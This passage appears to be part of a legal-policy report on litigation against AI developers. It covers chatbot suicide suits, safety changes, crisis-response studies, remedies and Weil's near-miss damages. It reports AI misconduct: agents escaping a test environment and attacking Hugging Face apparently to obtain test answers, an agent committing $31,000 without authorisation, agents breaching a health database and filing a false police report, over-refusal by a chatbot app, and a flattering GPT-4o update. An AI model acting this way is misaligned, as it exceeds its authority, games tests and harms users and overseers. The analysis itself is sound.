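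The same conflict affects sealing. OpenAI filed Adam's transcripts under seal with its answer, which protected the dead teenager's privacy but prevented anyone outside the case from checking the company's figure of 100 messages or seeing what else ChatGPT had written around them. A judge could protect his privacy by keeping the transcripts sealed and still release a count of each kind of response, with an expert's account of the context.

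### How specialised are the lawyers?

The lawyers suing AI developers have experience of suing technology companies. Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center now brings the same kind of design claim over chatbots that he brought over social media. Tech Justice Law does advocacy as well as legal work, and in May 2026 it published a guide called *Designing Technology Remedies*. That suggests it is more interested in terms that govern a company's conduct than a firm that relies on contingency fees would normally be.

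In Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a mother whose son died by suicide is seeking a court order as well as damages. Plaintiffs can easily include such a request in a complaint and drop it when the developer offers money, so it will mean more if she keeps it after the first settlement offers.

Edelson, which works on contingency, probably has the most technical expertise. It made its name in privacy cases and has a laboratory where engineers and lawyers test chatbots' safeguards and reverse-engineer AI systems. This lets the firm look for a defect before it has any internal documents, much as Mark Hood did with GM's ignition switch. Edelson also represents state attorneys general, advises legislators and has trained hundreds of federal judges on AI. In Galanter's terms, it is a repeat player that works on the rules as well as the cases.

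Edelson's firm somewhat overstates its record. It claims to have filed the first suit in every major category of AI harm, including wrongful death, but Bergman's firm and Tech Justice Law sued over Sewell Setzer's death ten months before Edelson sued for the Raines. The rivalry is useful when it leads lawyers to look for neglected harms, though Schulman's warning suggests it is less useful when they have to run one proceeding together.

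In an older case, Edelson represented the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and obtained a court-approved agreement that restricts sales of the technology to private buyers nationwide. The plaintiffs were organisations that wanted the company to change its conduct. The same lawyers may get a very different settlement, centred on compensation, for a family with funeral bills and lost income.

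A specialised plaintiffs' bar also shares documents, and the AI lawyers have made less progress on this. The steering committee in San Francisco can pool what it obtains for the coordinated cases. But the federal cases and the state governments have their own lawyers, and protective orders may stop these groups from sharing documents with each other. The eight states that sued in October share outside counsel, which reduces duplication. None of these arrangements is yet a permanent database like the one AIEG runs for lawyers who sue carmakers.

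Money is less of an obstacle. Hagens Berman, McKool Smith and the Lanier Law Firm are established firms that can afford to wait several years for a fee. Edelson was also part of the team that won a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic over its use of copyrighted books to train Claude. If the lawyers received 15% of that, or $225 million, and Edelson got a tenth of their share, its $22.5 million would pay for the $5 million of preparation in the earlier example more than four times over. Fees from asbestos and tobacco cases financed later campaigns in the same way.

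## What AI developers changed after being sued

Families have been suing AI developers since October 2024, but none of their cases against OpenAI or Character.AI has reached a verdict. Meanwhile, both companies have made considerable and formally voluntary changes to their chatbots.

### Suits and product changes

On the day that Megan Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Such measures take more than a day to build and test, so the company had probably been working on them already, perhaps because it expected a lawsuit.

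A year later, Character.AI went much further. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25 and be limited to two hours a day until then (Fortune, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) expected about 10% of the app's 20 million users to leave. That is an expensive change for a start-up. In the economic model, a company makes such a change only if it expects to pay for much of the harm or faces pressure from something other than liability.

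Character.AI said it was responding to news reports, regulators' questions, and feedback from safety experts and parents. Futurism noted that the company's announcement didn't mention the lawsuits or cite any internal safety research. Leaving out the lawsuits is weak evidence that they didn't influence the company, because plaintiffs' lawyers could have quoted any mention of them as an admission.

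OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on August 26, the day the Raines sued the company. It wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in a crisis made it important to do so now. It also admitted that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. The cases seem to have brought the announcement forward, though OpenAI may have been responding to the deaths or the press coverage rather than the lawsuit.

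A week after the suit, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and said the work was already under way. Some evidence supports the claim that the work had already begun. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a post about healthy use of the chatbot, came out three weeks before the suit. And in April 2025, before any family had sued it over a death, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. The withdrawal took about a week, according to Lawdragon (2026).

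In September 2025 OpenAI also announced a version of ChatGPT with stricter rules for users it identifies as under 18 (CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*). This version later became a separate product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically moves users to it if its system estimates that they are minors. It adds that the teen version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that may alert a friend or relative when a user seems to be in danger.

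| Suit | Later change | Other pressures at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Garcia sues Character.AI | Same day: measures against sexual conversations with minors | Criticism of the company over her son's death |
| By autumn 2025: several more families have sued Character.AI | November 25, 2025: no open-ended chat for under-18s | News reports, regulators' questions, a bill in the US Senate |
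| August 26, 2025: the Raines sue OpenAI | September 2025: parental controls | A warning letter from state attorneys general, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots |
| November 2025: seven more suits against OpenAI | January 2026: age prediction | A new California law on companion chatbots, Character.AI's ban two months earlier |
| The same seven suits, which concern GPT-4o | February 2026: OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Newer models had replaced it for most users |
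| April 2026: first Tumbler Ridge suits | May 7, 2026: Trusted Contact | Florida's plans for a criminal investigation of OpenAI |
| June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI | August 18, 2026: ChatGPT for Teens | Meta's trial against four states opens the same day |

### Why the dates prove little

In every row a change follows a suit, but this order alone doesn't show that the suit caused the change, because the company may already have been planning it. OpenAI released Trusted Contact within weeks of the first Tumbler Ridge suits. But it had said in August 2025 that it was considering such a feature, and *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) promised it in February, two months before those suits.

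Similarly, OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and before the Raines sued, but restored it within days because users protested. The later suits gave the company another reason to retire a model it already wanted to replace.

The dates would be hard to interpret even without such histories. A death can lead to a lawsuit, a front-page story and a letter from a regulator in the same month, so any of them could have caused a change that followed. A company that announces a safety feature every month will announce one within a month of any lawsuit, whether or not the suit prompted it. Companies also make some changes to avoid being sued, so no lawsuit precedes them.

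A company can also introduce a safeguard partly to use it in court. After eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the company cited its age-specific protections in response, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). By then 42 states were also investigating OpenAI, so it had many reasons to want safeguards it could cite in its defence.

Internal documents would be much better evidence. If OpenAI's July 2025 schedule had parental controls launching the following spring, and its schedule a week after the Raines sued had them launching in September, that would show the suit, or the publicity around it, had brought them forward by several months. A memo comparing the cost of age prediction with expected payments to families would show how the company weighed liability. Employees could testify about who had asked for a feature before the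 suit and why managers had refused. No such documents or testimony are public yet.

Another approach is to compare developers that families have sued with those they haven't. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a guide for litigators and judges, lists private suits over chatbots against Character.AI, OpenAI and Google, but none against Anthropic, which makes Claude, or xAI, which makes Grok.

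*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested models from both groups. An AI played users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis, mania or depression in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another AI scored the chatbots from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful). Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and the newer Grok model scored worst.

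The best and worst models therefore both came from companies that were not on the list of suits. OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 can't be a response to the Raines' suit either, because they sued later in the month that GPT-5 came out. These facts count against the idea that developers improve only when they are sued, but they don't show that lawsuits have no effect. Anthropic's managers could read about Garcia's suit, for example. If a company takes more care because a competitor is in court, the suit has worked as a deterrent, but a comparison like this one would miss that effect.

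### Are the chatbots safer?

OpenAI's own figures are the most encouraging. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that broke the company's standards by 65–80% in several kinds of mental health conversation. The share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% on a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% on a similar test for psychosis, mania and related problems.

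OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the conversations and built the automatic grader, so part of the rise may only reflect that the company trained the model to pass its own test. Ratings by clinicians it hired are better evidence. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

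The best independent comparison over time comes from a team led by RAND researchers. In 2025 the team asked several chatbots 30 questions about suicide, and clinicians rated how dangerous a direct answer to each would be. ChatGPT answered the high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. The chatbot also tended to avoid answering people who were looking for help.

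Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, repeated the test in March 2026, asking each question 100 times. The ChatGPT app now answered the five high-risk questions directly 41% of the time on average. It answered every time when asked where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good resources online. The app had become both more careful with dangerous questions and more willing to help, as a real safety improvement should make it. But it still answered one of the six most dangerous questions directly in 25 of 100 attempts.

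The same study tested five developers' models in the developers' own apps and through the application programming interface (API) that other companies use to build products on them. The models gave direct answers to high-risk questions 48% of the time in the apps and 80% of the time through the API, which usually lacks the apps' safeguards. Families have mostly sued over the developers' own apps, so a developer worried about lawsuits would add protection there first. Developers also leave the API less restricted on purpose, so that customers can set their own rules. A teenager who talks to a character in a video game built on one of these models may therefore get much weaker protection.

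Some tests found that newer models gave harmful answers more often. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, sent 120 requests about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to two OpenAI models. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53% of them and the older GPT-4o to 43%, Quinn reports. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested three successive models with the same requests. On self-harm and suicide, GPT-5 gave harmful answers 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the Raines sued.

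Yet in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a study of 2,160 simulated crises, GPT-5 improved the situation in 92% of its responses about suicide and 72% of those about addiction. The studies probably disagree because they tested different things. A model can respond kindly to a man who says he wants to die and still answer a direct request for dangerous information, especially if the person asking gives an innocent reason.

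The most recent test shows that a safeguard can be nearly universal without solving the problem. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, then turned down every suggestion to seek help, up to ten times. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply.

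The chatbots then differed widely in how long they persisted with the recommendation. Eight dropped it after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept it up through 9.94 refusals on average. In all five pairs of successive versions tested, the newer chatbot gave up sooner. The two OpenAI pairs showed the largest drop, with the newer versions persisting through about half as many refusals as the older ones.

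A model that stops recommending help sooner isn't always worse. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about it once the user had changed the subject. Still, only 2% of the replies that urged people to get help asked what was stopping them, as suicide prevention volunteers learn to do. Nobody has tested which approach works best for users who refuse help.

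The pattern fits the prediction that unclear standards push companies towards precautions that a jury can see. A crisis line in the first reply is easy to check, and California has required it of companion chatbots since January 2026. A chatbot's behaviour after the third refusal is harder to judge, no law specifies it, and developers handle it differently. But the California law may explain the uniform first reply as well as any lawsuit does, and OpenAI had trained its models to refer people to crisis lines long before the law or the lawsuits.

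None of these studies counts injuries. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 900 million weekly users it reported four months later, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. A small improvement in how ChatGPT responds to them could prevent more harm than the lawsuits will compensate, but outsiders can't see what happens to these users after they close the app.

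### Defensive practices

Much of what critics call defensive practice protects users enough to be worth its drawbacks. But developers also use the word "safety" for some measures that mainly protect the company.

Arbitration clauses are the clearest case of a developer limiting its legal exposure without changing how its product treats people. OpenAI's standard terms send most disputes with American consumers to a private arbitrator instead of a jury, and rule out class actions. This makes it less likely that other users will hear of a danger. But the clauses are older than the suits over suicides, so they aren't a response to them. They also have limits, since a murdered woman's family can argue that she never agreed to ChatGPT's terms.

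**Intrusive discovery requests**, like OpenAI's request for a list of people who attended Adam Raine's memorial, also don't make users safer. In February 2026 OpenAI said it seeks only information relevant to the case and the specific allegations. A request becomes defensive practice only if it asks for more than the court needs, and a judge can narrow a request that does.

**Disclaimers** vary in how much they help users. ChatGPT for Teens regularly reminds users that they are talking to an AI. The reminder alone probably does little for a lonely 15-year-old who already knows that. But OpenAI combined it with rules against romantic language and claims of consciousness, which change what the chatbot says, so the package isn't merely defensive.

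**Broad refusals** can harm users. In the RAND-led test, the researchers told Grok that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. Grok gave a direct answer every time through the API, but the Grok app never did in 100 attempts. A reply without a direct answer may still point to a support organisation, but the app withheld help that the underlying model could give. If xAI did this to avoid blame, it was defensive practice. However, the company's motive isn't public, and the app was also the most cautious of the five with high-risk questions, so a crude filter could explain both results.

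Developers reasonably complain that restrictions can make chatbots less useful. Sam Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT can give people a supportive place to work through their feelings and steer them towards friends, family or a professional. Someone who can't get an appointment for two months may have nobody else to ask at 3 a.m. Cantor and colleagues, who have no product to defend, agree that refusing to engage can itself do harm.

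Safety and usefulness don't always conflict, however. In 2026 OpenAI tested a system that gives ChatGPT short summaries of earlier warning signs, so it can recognise a risk that builds up slowly. OpenAI reported that in ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. A developer that can target a safeguard this well has less justification for refusing every request on a sensitive topic.

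**Age limits** remain hard to classify. Australia's eSafety Commissioner confirms that Character.AI's ban took effect, but from the start there were doubts about how the company would check ages and whether the ban would solve the wider problem (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025)). Ending a relationship with a chatbot can also hurt users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes the risk that a company will withdraw the product among these traits, because some users form bonds with AI companions like those between friends or partners. This applies equally to adults who were attached to GPT-4o.

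Age prediction is less severe than a ban because teenagers keep a restricted version of the chatbot, but it misclassifies some teenagers and some adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and that the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would restrict 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the restricted users would be adults, and ten teenagers would still have the adult version. Adults can remove the restrictions by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), but this means giving up some privacy. The safety benefit seems likely to outweigh this drawback, provided that the teenage version is safer. OpenAI now publishes test results for under-18s, which is a first step towards checking that.

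**Putting less research in writing** would be the most damaging defensive practice, but there is little evidence that AI developers have done this so far. They have an incentive to, as Meta did, because internal research can be used against them in court. In July 2026, Tech Justice Law announced a suit accusing OpenAI of ignoring its own internal research. Yet OpenAI has published more about mental health since the Raines sued, including an estimate of how many of its users may be suicidal, which plaintiffs could easily use against it. It also added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. But a company can publish polished results while its staff become more careful about what they write to each other, and only discovery could show whether that has happened.

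### What plaintiffs' lawyers want changed

*Designing Technology Remedies* is the most detailed list of conduct terms for AI so far. Its organisers reviewed nearly 100 settlements and court orders, and interviewed engineers, plaintiffs' lawyers and staff from state attorneys general's offices. Tech Justice Law helped write it, so it is partly one side's negotiating position. Chapman and colleagues argue that payments alone are unlikely to prevent future harm because AI companies can easily absorb them. An economist would reply that the deterrent effect depends on whether the companies expect to keep paying.

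The guide recommends bans on specific designs over tools that users have to find and switch on. For chatbots, the banned designs could include replies that use emotional manipulation to keep a conversation going, and training choices that make a model flatter its users. Where a ban for everyone would go too far, the guide recommends making safer settings the default, since most people never change a default. Minors, for example, would get a version that doesn't imitate a human.

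By this standard, OpenAI's first response to the Raines' lawsuit was weaker than its later ones. The parental controls of September 2025 work only if a parent links their account to the teenager's, and few people use such tools. The later ChatGPT for Teens turns on automatically.

Chapman and colleagues also want terms that reach inside the company:

- **Pay.** Bonuses should not depend on measures, such as late-night use, that go along with the harm. Settlements with opioid makers ended bonuses for selling more pills.
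- **Monitoring.** An independent monitor should audit the company and report regularly.
- **Measurement.** The company should run experiments in which a random group of users goes without a new feature, so that its effects become visible. This would suit a feature such as long-term memory. It would be hard to justify for a suicide safeguard, because some people would have to go without it.
- **Openness.** The public should be able to read documents from the litigation, and researchers should get data about the harms.

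They leave out staff training, a standard term in federal privacy settlements, because it hasn't been shown to improve design. They also reject terms that rely on asking users for consent, because people stop reading the requests. They accept age checks only if the company also uses other protections and measures how many minors get through and how many adults it wrongly blocks.

OpenAI has already adopted several of the design terms for teenagers, but it did so voluntarily and could reverse them. A new release can also weaken a protection without any announcement, as the drop in persistence between successive models shows. A court-approved settlement with a monitor would make it harder to remove or weaken protections unnoticed. The settlement would also have to specify a required result, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on an agreed test, because a term written for one model could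 be obsolete within months.

The harshest remedy in the guide has a precedent outside chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had built with them. If a chatbot had learned from children's conversations without proper consent, a similar term could force its developer to destroy a model that was very expensive to train. Any developer would take that threat seriously, but it addresses how the company got its data, not how the chatbot behaves.

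The eight states that sued in October 2026 want penalties and changes to ChatGPT, but they also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company can ensure that it is aligned with human values, Newsroom America reports. A monitor can check whether an app hides a feature from teenagers at night, but there is no agreed test for whether a self-improving model is aligned with human values. A judge who granted this request would have to invent a test or stop the work altogether.

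## Which AI risks lawsuits can reach

A law firm that works on contingency needs an injured client, evidence of what caused the injury, a defendant who can pay, and enough similar clients to earn back the millions it spends on experts and documents. Such a firm could not have asked a court to stop self-improving AI, as the eight states did. AI harms vary a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

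| Harm | Injury | Causation | Defendant who can pay | Enough similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a user, with chat logs | Grave and personal | Disputed, but the logs help | Yes, if a large developer made the model | Yes |
| Financial loss | Clear but often small | Often easy to trace | Yes, but the contract may limit what it owes | Many, but hard to combine |
| Diffuse social harm | Tiny for each person | Almost impossible for one person to prove | Yes | No claim worth bringing |
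| Misuse by a third party | Often grave | Runs through someone else's crime | The developer, rarely the criminal | Some, clustered around attacks |
| Actions by autonomous agents | So far mostly intrusions into computers | Logs help, but fault is unclear | Yes, if a large developer ran the agent | Not yet |
| Catastrophe | Enormous | Uncertain | No | Only afterwards |

### Small losses, thin harms and other people's crimes

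Suicides and delusions meet the conditions best, which is probably why specialists started there. Financial losses look easier to prove but pay lawyers badly. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. In the end he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Even if he had lost the whole $31,000, a lawyer with an even chance of winning and a 40% fee could expect only $6,200, which might not cover one expert's report.

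American courts also tend to reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial loss, which leaves the plaintiff to sue under a contract that the developer wrote. A class action could combine thousands of small losses, but OpenAI's terms bar most American consumers from class actions. The gap mainly affects plaintiffs with small losses, since a bank that loses $50 million to a faulty agent can pay its own lawyers by the hour.

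Diffuse harms are worse suited to private suits. The eight states allege, among other things, that ChatGPT damages users' critical thinking, Bernard and Hendrix report. Suppose chatbots made a million students slightly worse at writing, and each later earned $200 less as a result. The total harm would be $200 million, but no student could prove her share of it or afford to try. A state could still sue under consumer protection law if the developer had advertised that its chatbot improved students' writing. Where the developer made no relevant claim, as when jobs disappear because employers buy AI, there may be no defendant and no grounds for a suit.

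Misuse causes grave injuries, but a criminal's decision comes between the developer and the victim, which was a large part of the gun makers' defence. A RAND guide by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, concludes that developers face significant liability for misuse of their models, but that courts in different states may treat such cases very differently.

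According to the guide, ordinary tort law already covers how developers build, store, test and release their models. A developer that let thieves copy a dangerous model could face claims over what the thieves did with it. A company is more likely to be liable if it skips safety practices its leading competitors follow, such as rigorous testing or safeguards against misuse. Better practice at one company can raise the legal standard for the others, so the RAND team suggests that safety advocates develop and publicise such practices. If all developers are lax, plaintiffs have less to compare them with, but courts can still find a whole industry careless, as a federal appeals court did in 1932 with tugboats that had no working radios.

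Proving causation in a large attack would be difficult. Suppose somebody uses a model to help make a pathogen. Investigators would have to catch him, recover his conversations, and show that the model gave him help he couldn't have found in a textbook. If he had downloaded the model and run it on his own computer, the developer would have no logs of those conversations.

### Agents that nobody told to do it

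An agent can also cause harm that neither its user nor its developer intended. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates other agents to help write it, and they copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because the law doesn't treat them as persons. The user asked for something lawful, and the developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool.

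Foreseeability is the main difficulty, because proximate causation usually depends on it and nobody can predict an agent's exact steps. One answer is that developers can foresee misbehaviour in general, even if they can't foresee each instance. Yao accepts that this supports a duty of care for developers, but points out that it doesn't show how to divide the blame between developer and user. Yao proposes that courts use the log to find where the agent departed from its assigned task. In the Davos case, the user had authorised contact with the organisers but not a $31,000 commitment.

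Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

California's suit against OpenAI is the most important case about AI agents so far, and there is no user to blame in it. In July 2026, about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

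The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* addresses the foreseeability problem directly. It alleges that OpenAI tested experimental models in a flawed environment without the safeguards it puts on its public models, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Because the state's case is about containment and monitoring, the state doesn't have to explain what happened inside the models.

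A contingency-fee firm would have had little reason to bring this case, because the intruders reached only five customer datasets and Hugging Face found no other customer-facing material affected. California can sue without a badly injured client. OpenAI has already acknowledged to the state's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. California complains that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In discovery, the state could ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more.

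OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified. Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their own systems took unsanctioned actions in cybersecurity tests, according to CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Their disclosures weaken the suggestion that OpenAI is unusually careless, but also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

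California's public nuisance claim is legally uncertain. The state must show a substantial interference with a right the public shares, and this attack did limited damage. Oklahoma's highest court overturned the state's opioid judgment because it thought the judgment stretched nuisance law too far, and OpenAI will presumably make the same argument.

The unfair competition claim has a firmer basis if OpenAI's safety statements were false, but the penalties could be trivial. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, so OpenAI would owe up to $400,000 if a judge counted 80 incidents, or up to $5 billion if the judge counted a million misled users. A court order on testing would probably matter more than the money. A monitor could also check compliance with an order to isolate test environments and watch them constantly, unlike an order to align a model with human values.

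In August 2026 Iowa led 15 states in a letter demanding an explanation from OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). When Iowa sued in October, it included a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

Much of the suit takes an approach that has worked in Iowa. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court let a consumer fraud case against TikTok proceed, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Secures Another Victory Against TikTok* (2026). In May a lower court let most of a case against the gaming platform Roblox proceed, according to the same office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Victory in Fight to Protect Iowa Children* (2026). That case accuses Roblox of misleading parents about its safety tools.

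The testing count is harder to bring under consumer fraud law, because parents read a company's safety claims but don't buy its internal experiments. To the extent that Iowa relies on that law, it will have to connect the experiment to something OpenAI sold or told to Iowans. It may argue that OpenAI promised customers it would test its models safely, in which case OpenAI could respond by promising less.

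### Making small accidents pay for large risks

Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent a catastrophe if the damages would exceed the developer's assets. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy for this judgment-proof problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts award punitive damages when a victim sues over a near miss, a smaller accident in which the same failure could have been disastrous. These damages would reflect the larger risk the developer took, so it would pay for that risk before a catastrophe, while it still has money.

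Suppose a flaw in a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion more harm than the developer and any insurer could pay for. The expected value of that uninsurable harm is $100 million. The same flaw will also cause about ten small accidents, each costing $1 million. A $40 million precaution would halve both risks, preventing $55 million of expected harm.

Under ordinary liability, the developer expects to pay $10 million for the small accidents. The precaution would save it only $5 million, so it doesn't spend the $40 million. (Its own assets are also at stake in a catastrophe, but a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $20 billion adds only $2 million to its expected costs.) Weil's rule would spread the $100 million over the ten accidents, adding $10 million in punitive damages to each. The developer would then expect to pay $110 million. The precaution would save it $55 million, so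 it would spend the $40 million.

The rule would also change which cases lawyers want. With a 40% fee and an even chance of winning, a lawyer's expected fee from a $1 million accident is $200,000. At $11 million, the expected fee is $2.2 million, so specialists would have good reason to search for near misses.

Weil would combine this with compulsory insurance, and with strict liability for the most dangerous AI development, much as the law treats blasting. The word "uninsurable" is accurate here. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

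Weil's proposal needs changes in the law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, while his rule would apply even without such fault, to a developer whose risk happened to be exposed. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which is the ratio in the example. With only two expected accidents, the ratio would be fifty. In 2007 the court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Weil's damages are for a risk that hasn't yet harmed anybody, so that ruling may or may not apply to them.

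Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe either. If it is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the right award per accident is $100 million. Experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and a jury would have to choose between them after a few days of testimony. Regulators would face the same uncertainty, but they can revise a rule, whereas a verdict is meant to be final.

Developers might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that an $8 million patch prevents nine of the ten small accidents but does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. If the award stays at $10 million, the expected bill falls from $110 million to $11 million, so the developer buys the patch and ignores the underlying flaw. Weil proposes higher damages where the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the larger risk. This is sensible,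 but the jury would have to understand the flaw, perhaps better than the developer does. Some catastrophes may also happen without a small accident first, in which case the rule would yield no damages.

Finally, a rule that charges developers $10 million for each near miss gives them a strong reason to hide incidents that safety researchers badly want to hear about. The rule would work better alongside a duty to report incidents, with a serious penalty for concealing them.

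### Suing to stop development

On November 12, 2026, before any catastrophe or verdict, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

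The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists some of the practices they call unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, citing both past incidents and future harm. The incidents include an agent getting into an Australian government health database and another sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

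The lead lawyer in the suit, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. The suit seeks no damages, so its lawyers can't take a contingency fee. California sometimes makes defendants pay the legal fees of plaintiffs who win a public benefit, but few firms would take a case on the chance of such an award.

The nonprofits face several legal hurdles:

- **Standing.** Since 2004 a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's attorney general is exempt. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fighting a practice, though not time spent preparing the lawsuit. The nonprofits may therefore clear this hurdle, but they have to prove it against each company.
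- **A law to break.** A practice can be "unlawful" only if some other law forbids it, and no statute forbids building advanced AI. The companies can argue that California chose to regulate frontier models in SB 53 instead of banning them, and that a judge shouldn't override the choice. The nonprofits can answer that the law also covers "unfair" practices and that breaking into computers is already illegal. That supports an order against unsafe testing better than an order against all development.
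- **The remedy.** A judge would have to define which models count as new or advanced, decide when development could resume, and supervise five of the world's largest technology projects. California courts can decline unfair competition cases that would require them to make complex economic policy.

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were already sceptical about such suits in September. A total halt seems very unlikely, but the suit could still matter if it survived a motion to dismiss, because the nonprofits could then demand all five companies' internal risk assessments. Suing five competitors together also avoids the problem Meta raised in its settlement, that a company bound alone loses customers to the others. The five could still lose customers to developers outside California's reach, including Chinese ones.

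Much of the complaint consists of warnings by the companies' own leaders, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". If such statements help plaintiffs, lawyers will advise executives to stop making them, and the public will know less about what developers believe.

Florida made a narrower request in September, when it asked the judge in its existing case to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. The motion may not have caused the pause, since the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI a separate reason to pause.

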